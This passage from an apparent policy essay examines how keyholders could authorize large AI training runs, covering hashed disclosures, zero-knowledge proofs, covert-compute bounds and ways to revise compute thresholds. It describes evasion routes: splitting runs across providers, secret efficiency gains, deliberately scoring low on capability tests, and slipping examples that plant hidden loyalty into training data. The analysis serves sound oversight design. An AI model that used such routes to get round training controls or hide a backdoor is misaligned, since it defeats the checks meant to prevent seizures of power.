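Developers could protect parts of the approval request, such as the parameter count and training data mixture, in the same way. They would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise a keyholder could find the parameter count by hashing every multiple of a billion up to 10 trillion, which takes only 10,000 guesses, and seeing which hash matched.

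The developer could publish the full entries a year later, when the model's size is less of a secret, and anyone could check them against the hashes. Delayed release would come too late to help the keyholders decide, but it would expose developers who lied and keyholders who approved something they shouldn't have. Like tamper-evident seals, it might not deter someone planning a coup.

Pseudonyms take little compute, but they can make it harder to find runs split across sites. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a network security system for organisations such as hospitals. The system replaces identifying details with hashes calculated using a secret key that is different at each site. A name always gets the same hash at one site, but nobody can match hashes from different sites without the keys.

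A register of computing jobs that replaces customer names with codes would have to match those codes across sites. If a developer spreads a run over three providers, all three must give the developer the same code, so they need a shared key. Anyone with that key could hash a list of company names and identify every customer on it. Pseudonyms also hide little when only a few companies could request 100,000 chips. They are more useful for the smaller jobs on the register, most of which are unrelated to frontier runs.

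### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else, but proving every step of a large training run is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a million steps would take 28 years, and the example model is about 100,000 times larger than that image model.

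Liang and colleagues leave out the training and prove how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer can't train on it.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves the score.

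For 512 tokens of text, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. These times are totals for operations that Liang and colleagues mostly measured separately, using artificial data. The commitment takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, which would be 34 to 39 hours for the trillion-parameter model on the same single chip.

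A proof like this could give keyholders a trustworthy test result between instalments of a run, but it doesn't show how much compute the training took. For that, a developer could prove in zero knowledge that the signed meter readings add up to less than the approved amount. This second proof would cover 100,000 readings instead of 10²⁶ operations, so it should take far less computation, but the keyholders would have to trust the meters. It also wouldn't rule out another run on undeclared chips.

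Some questions can't be answered this way even with unlimited computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can keep the underlying data private for every check that depends on an outside source, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment.

The proof uses an enormous table of random bits, and the only way to read an entry is to ask the outside source about its row. A developer claims to know a row that contains only zeros. No method can both detect a false claim and hide the row, because the developer can invent the zeros unless the auditor asks about the row, and asking tells the auditor which row it is.

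Private proofs may still be possible for some checks. Adding up meter readings, for example, needs no outside judgement. But deciding whether a set of training data would make a model loyal to one person may well need an outside expert. Chiesa and colleagues show that privacy becomes possible again if the outside source, here the expert, signs its answers. The developer can then prove that the signed answers support its claim. The keyholders see nothing confidential, but the expert still does, and everyone has to trust the expert to answer honestly and keep the signing key safe.

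### What keyholders can't judge without seeing more

Showing keyholders less workload data makes them less useful for spying but easier to deceive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how tightly a power meter can limit hidden computing. If inspectors have only the meter and the declared number format, the bound is 1.16. If they can also repeat the declared work on their own hardware, and several further assumptions hold, the bound falls to 0.059, about 20 times tighter. No inspector can yet meet all these conditions, and repeating the work requires access to the very information a developer would want to keep confidential.

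Keyholders might miss a hidden loyalty like the one described earlier. If an insider slipped the examples that train it into an approved run, neither the total compute nor the power readings would look unusual. The examples would make up only 0.006% of the data. If all documents were the same length, a reviewer would have to read about 38,000 chosen at random for a 90% chance of seeing at least one example, and would then have to recognise it. Keyholders who have only hashes of the data can't do this review.

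The best compromise is probably to give different people different information. All keyholders should know the applicant, the maximum compute, the list of chips, who will have access to the finished model and the results of the tests. These facts matter most for judging the risk of a coup, and few of them reveal much about how the developer trains its models. A small group of independent reviewers could examine the data and code on the developer's premises and sign their answers to questions fixed in advance. If the reviewers couldn't vouch for the data, the keyholders could refuse the request without seeing it.

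This arrangement makes the reviewers attractive targets for bribery and threats. Using two teams chosen by different keyholders would make it harder to bribe reviewers into giving a false answer, but it would double the number of people who could leak the developer's secrets.

### A view of every rival's work

The combined records of all runs may be more sensitive than any single request. If keyholders receive about five requests a week, anyone who can read them all will know which developers are training large models, how large the models are, and when they will be finished. Someone planning to seize power could use this information to pick the strongest model and the best day to take it.

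O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could also speed up the AI race. A developer that learned it was behind might neglect safety to catch up, and those ahead might rush to keep their lead merely because they feared leaks. Governments would be especially reluctant to reveal military work, but exempting it would leave out some of the organisations most capable of a coup.

They also recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. Its built-in backdoor would have let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Manufacturers never adopted it widely, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because weaknesses in the technology could have led to leaks.

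Encrypting the register with a key divided among the keyholders could avoid creating a similar backdoor. Suppose there are five keyholders and each has a 2% chance of leaking its information in a given year. If all five have a full copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If three must combine their parts of the key to read anything, the chance that enough parts leak to expose the register is less than 0.01%, provided the leaks are independent. Any three keyholders could still conspire to read everything.

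A program in a trusted execution environment could continue the search for split runs by comparing the register's entries and releasing only alerts, so nobody would need to open the register. The keyholders would have to notify the developer before reading the entries behind an alert, in line with O'Gara and colleagues' view that disclosure should ideally happen only with the owner's knowledge and consent. The developer could refuse, but that would count towards a pause, just as refusing to answer a query would.

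## Adjusting the threshold as algorithms become more efficient

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP weakens every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP will need only 1.7 × 10²⁵. The example cluster could then train it in under five days instead of 29, without authorization from the keyholders.

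### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in training range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main ones. Ho and colleagues published the oldest in 2024. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. It counts only pre-training and assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption, progress might have been as much as nine times slower.

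Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then described a model's capability C as

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed C fell each year by a factor of

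e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The factor is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mostly because k depends on only 12 models. Llama 2 alone gives about 4, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on a common index and, for each score, identifies the models that successively reached it with the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average is not very reliable. After a commenter objected that two wasteful models had distorted the average, the author removed them, and it dropped to 44-fold while the median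 stayed at 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Epoch AI settles on a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, after allowing for the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pre-training. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute for a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln r years. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, this gives:

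| Yearly improvement | Basis | Compute needed after one year | Time on the example cluster | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 days | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.8 days | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 1 year |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 days | 0.8 years |
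| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 hours | 0.6 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed to train a model with a given capability would fall from 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, to 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in about two years. A regulator who reviewed the threshold every five years would act far too late.

### Who gains from better algorithms

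*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. Weaker developers can reach capabilities that only the strongest had before (the access effect), while the strongest developers benefit from the same improvements and move further ahead (the performance effect).

Suppose one developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and another can use 10²⁷. After algorithms become six times as efficient, they can train models that would previously have taken 6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The smaller developer can train a more capable model than before, but its rival still has 100 times as much compute.

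The gap between developers with a lot of compute and those with little may widen as algorithms improve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. However, their experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way to the size of real models.

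The performance effect matters more for preventing one group from gaining sole control, because a capability that many developers share gives none of them a decisive lead. The access effect is still dangerous where a fixed level of capability is enough to cause harm, as in some cyber attacks.

A training threshold has to cover a capability only while few people have it, which may be just a year or two at the rate others catch up. It doesn't have to be lowered indefinitely to keep covering that capability as more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach it.

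The most worrying case is an improvement that one developer keeps secret. A company with a private tenfold gain in efficiency could use 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would take anyone else almost 10²⁷, and the run would not need multi-party authorization. Published estimates of algorithmic progress would not include the gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. That makes a secret breakthrough harder for a small group, but a large company could run many such tests while keeping each one below 10²⁶ FLOP.

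### Distillation and longer reasoning

Distillation from existing models explains part of the catch-up. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same saving were possible for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the example cluster could train a distilled copy in 21 hours.

Distillation mainly helps followers, because someone has to train the teacher model first. A developer that has trained nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP can't use it to exceed what 10²⁵ FLOP can achieve. But distillation could also matter at the frontier. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, a model that needed far more pre-training than most. The earlier proposal to count a parent model's compute when the same developer trained both models would cover this case, but not a company that trains its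 model on the outputs of a competitor's public chatbot.

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI reports that on some mathematics and science tests, the first reasoning models achieved results that would otherwise have required about ten times as much training compute. This saving is much smaller than the hundredfold one in Ansari's illustration, but it would still shorten a 29-day run to about three days.

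Longer reasoning makes each use of a model more expensive. MIRI's post compares two Qwen models. The newer one took a tenth of the training compute and performed better, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer. The post suggests that this expense is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, citing a study in which AI systems developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that if dangerous results require a lot of reasoning, the user may need a large cluster, which inspectors could already be watching.

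Running a model also takes less compute each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.5 times, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. This is lower than most of the training figures, but it doesn't mean progress has slowed, because the estimate gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model. At 2.5 times a year, the planning staff of 1,000 copies that occupied 250 chips would need only 100 chips a year later.

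### Hooker's objection

These trends support Sara Hooker's view that training compute is an unreliable guide to risk. According to Ansari's summary of her 2024 argument, thresholds also ignore what developers can do after training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the usual reply that a threshold should only be a filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that regulators need a way to update it.

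Events since then have supported much of the objection. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A threshold set between their compute levels would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Reasoning models also improved capabilities in a way that the people who set the threshold could hardly have allowed for.

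But compute still helps predict capability. Within each Llama family, more compute produced more capability, and across all the models that Ho and colleagues examined, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer with a thousand times less compute than the leaders is still very unlikely to have the best model. The reply therefore holds for a filter that picks out the largest projects, as long as somebody updates it.

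Methods for adjusting the threshold have been weak so far. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act allows changes to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but has no formula for making them. He cites a revision from Erben and colleagues that would raise it to 10²⁶ because frontier runs have grown so much. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary developers paperwork, but more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they make it possible to train equally capable models with less compute. A regulator has to decide which of these two problems the threshold is meant to solve.

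### Four ways to revise the number

**Scheduled lowering** would divide the threshold by a fixed factor each year. The keyholders would agree on the schedule once, and chips with a trustworthy clock could then apply it without further signatures. The earlier estimate was about five requests a week at 10²⁶ FLOP. Assuming the same chips and the same share of their time, that would rise after one year to about 15 a week if the factor were three, 30 if it were six, and 300 if it were 60.

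The schedule for lowering the threshold would almost certainly be wrong. If it assumed a threefold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency and the real one was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. The threshold would also keep falling after the capability had become common, so keyholders would spend their time on models that anyone could download.

**A relative threshold** would be set at a fraction of the largest known run, such as a tenth. Keyholders would agree on the fraction once, but somebody they all trusted would have to certify the largest run each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ after a year. The keyholders would still get about five requests a week if the world's computing power grew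 as fast, and about one if it didn't grow at all.

This method fits the aim of preventing a sole lead because it keeps the threshold close to the frontier. But after a sixfold gain in efficiency, the strongest model anyone could train without approval would match one trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the previous year's methods. A developer could also raise everyone's threshold with one enormous, wasteful run. Leading models can also use far less compute than the largest run. GPT-5 used a fifth as much as Grok 4, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have covered it, but one at a quarter would not.

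**Capability tests** would be a second trigger. Every developer would test its model when training passed, say, 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need approval to continue if the model exceeded an agreed level of ability in cyber attacks or AI research. The keyholders would have to agree on the tests, who runs them and the level that triggers approval. About 45 more runs a week would need testing. If a tenth of them exceeded the level, the keyholders would receive four or five extra requests a week, far fewer than if they lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP.

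Capability tests reflect secret algorithmic improvements, which a compute figure can't. Companies normally train models to score well, but a developer trying to evade authorization would want a model that did badly on the test and well afterwards. The tests also can't be run until part of the training is done, and a chip can't verify a score unless the testers sign it.

The keyholders could also use test results to decide when to hold an early review. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their scale could usually detect it within two or three months. But the scale also showed an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detected acceleration would be a reason to meet and discuss the threshold, but not to change it automatically.

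**Expiring licences** would change what happens when the keyholders can't agree. Suppose all five must sign any change. With a permanent threshold, one keyholder who favours a particular developer can block every attempt to lower it. If the chips instead accept the 10²⁶ threshold for only a year and then fall back to 10²⁵, all five must sign to keep it at 10²⁶. If they didn't renew it, the number of requests would rise from five a week to about 50.

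Expiry also lowers the threshold on chips whose owner refuses updates, because the lower threshold is already in the licence. But one keyholder could threaten to let the threshold lapse to extract concessions. A smaller drop would weaken that threat. If the threshold fell only to a third of its previous level, the keyholders would receive 15 requests a week after a lapse, which they could probably handle.

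| Method | Who must agree | Requests a week after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays at 10²⁶ | Nobody | 5 |
| Scheduled lowering, sixfold | Keyholders, once | 30 |
| A tenth of the largest run | Keyholders once, and a certifier every year | 1 to 5 |
| Tests above 10²⁵ | Keyholders, on the tests and the level | About 10, if a tenth of the models exceed the level |
| Expiring licence, falling to 10²⁵ | Keyholders, every year, to prevent the fall | 5 if renewed, 50 if not |

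The best combination looks like a yearly licence that falls to a third of its value unless renewed, together with tests above 10²⁵ FLOP. It doesn't require anyone to predict the rate of progress correctly, and the keyholders can stop lowering the threshold once a capability is common.

### Where lowering stops working

Each reduction in the threshold brings it closer to the amount of compute ordinary users have. A university with 300 of the example chips can perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 29 days. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in a little over three years the same run could produce a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip running for a year could do so after about five years of such improvement, or after about eight years if the improvement is threefold. These times would be longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small runs benefit less.

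Barnett expects controls on compute to become infeasible at about that point, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. His remedy is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, with governments tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. He thinks this might be possible because relatively few people can advance the frontier, but it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. Restricting research would also be much more intrusive than the gate.

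The hardware may arrive too late for a threshold based on today's capabilities. By the earlier estimate, chips with built-in meters will not cover frontier training before mid-2030. By then, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or 1.3 × 10²³ if it improves sixfold. Requiring authorization for that capability would produce roughly 300 requests a week in the slower case and 3,800 in the faster one. The keyholders would have to leave that capability ungated and base their first threshold on what only a few developers could train in 2030.
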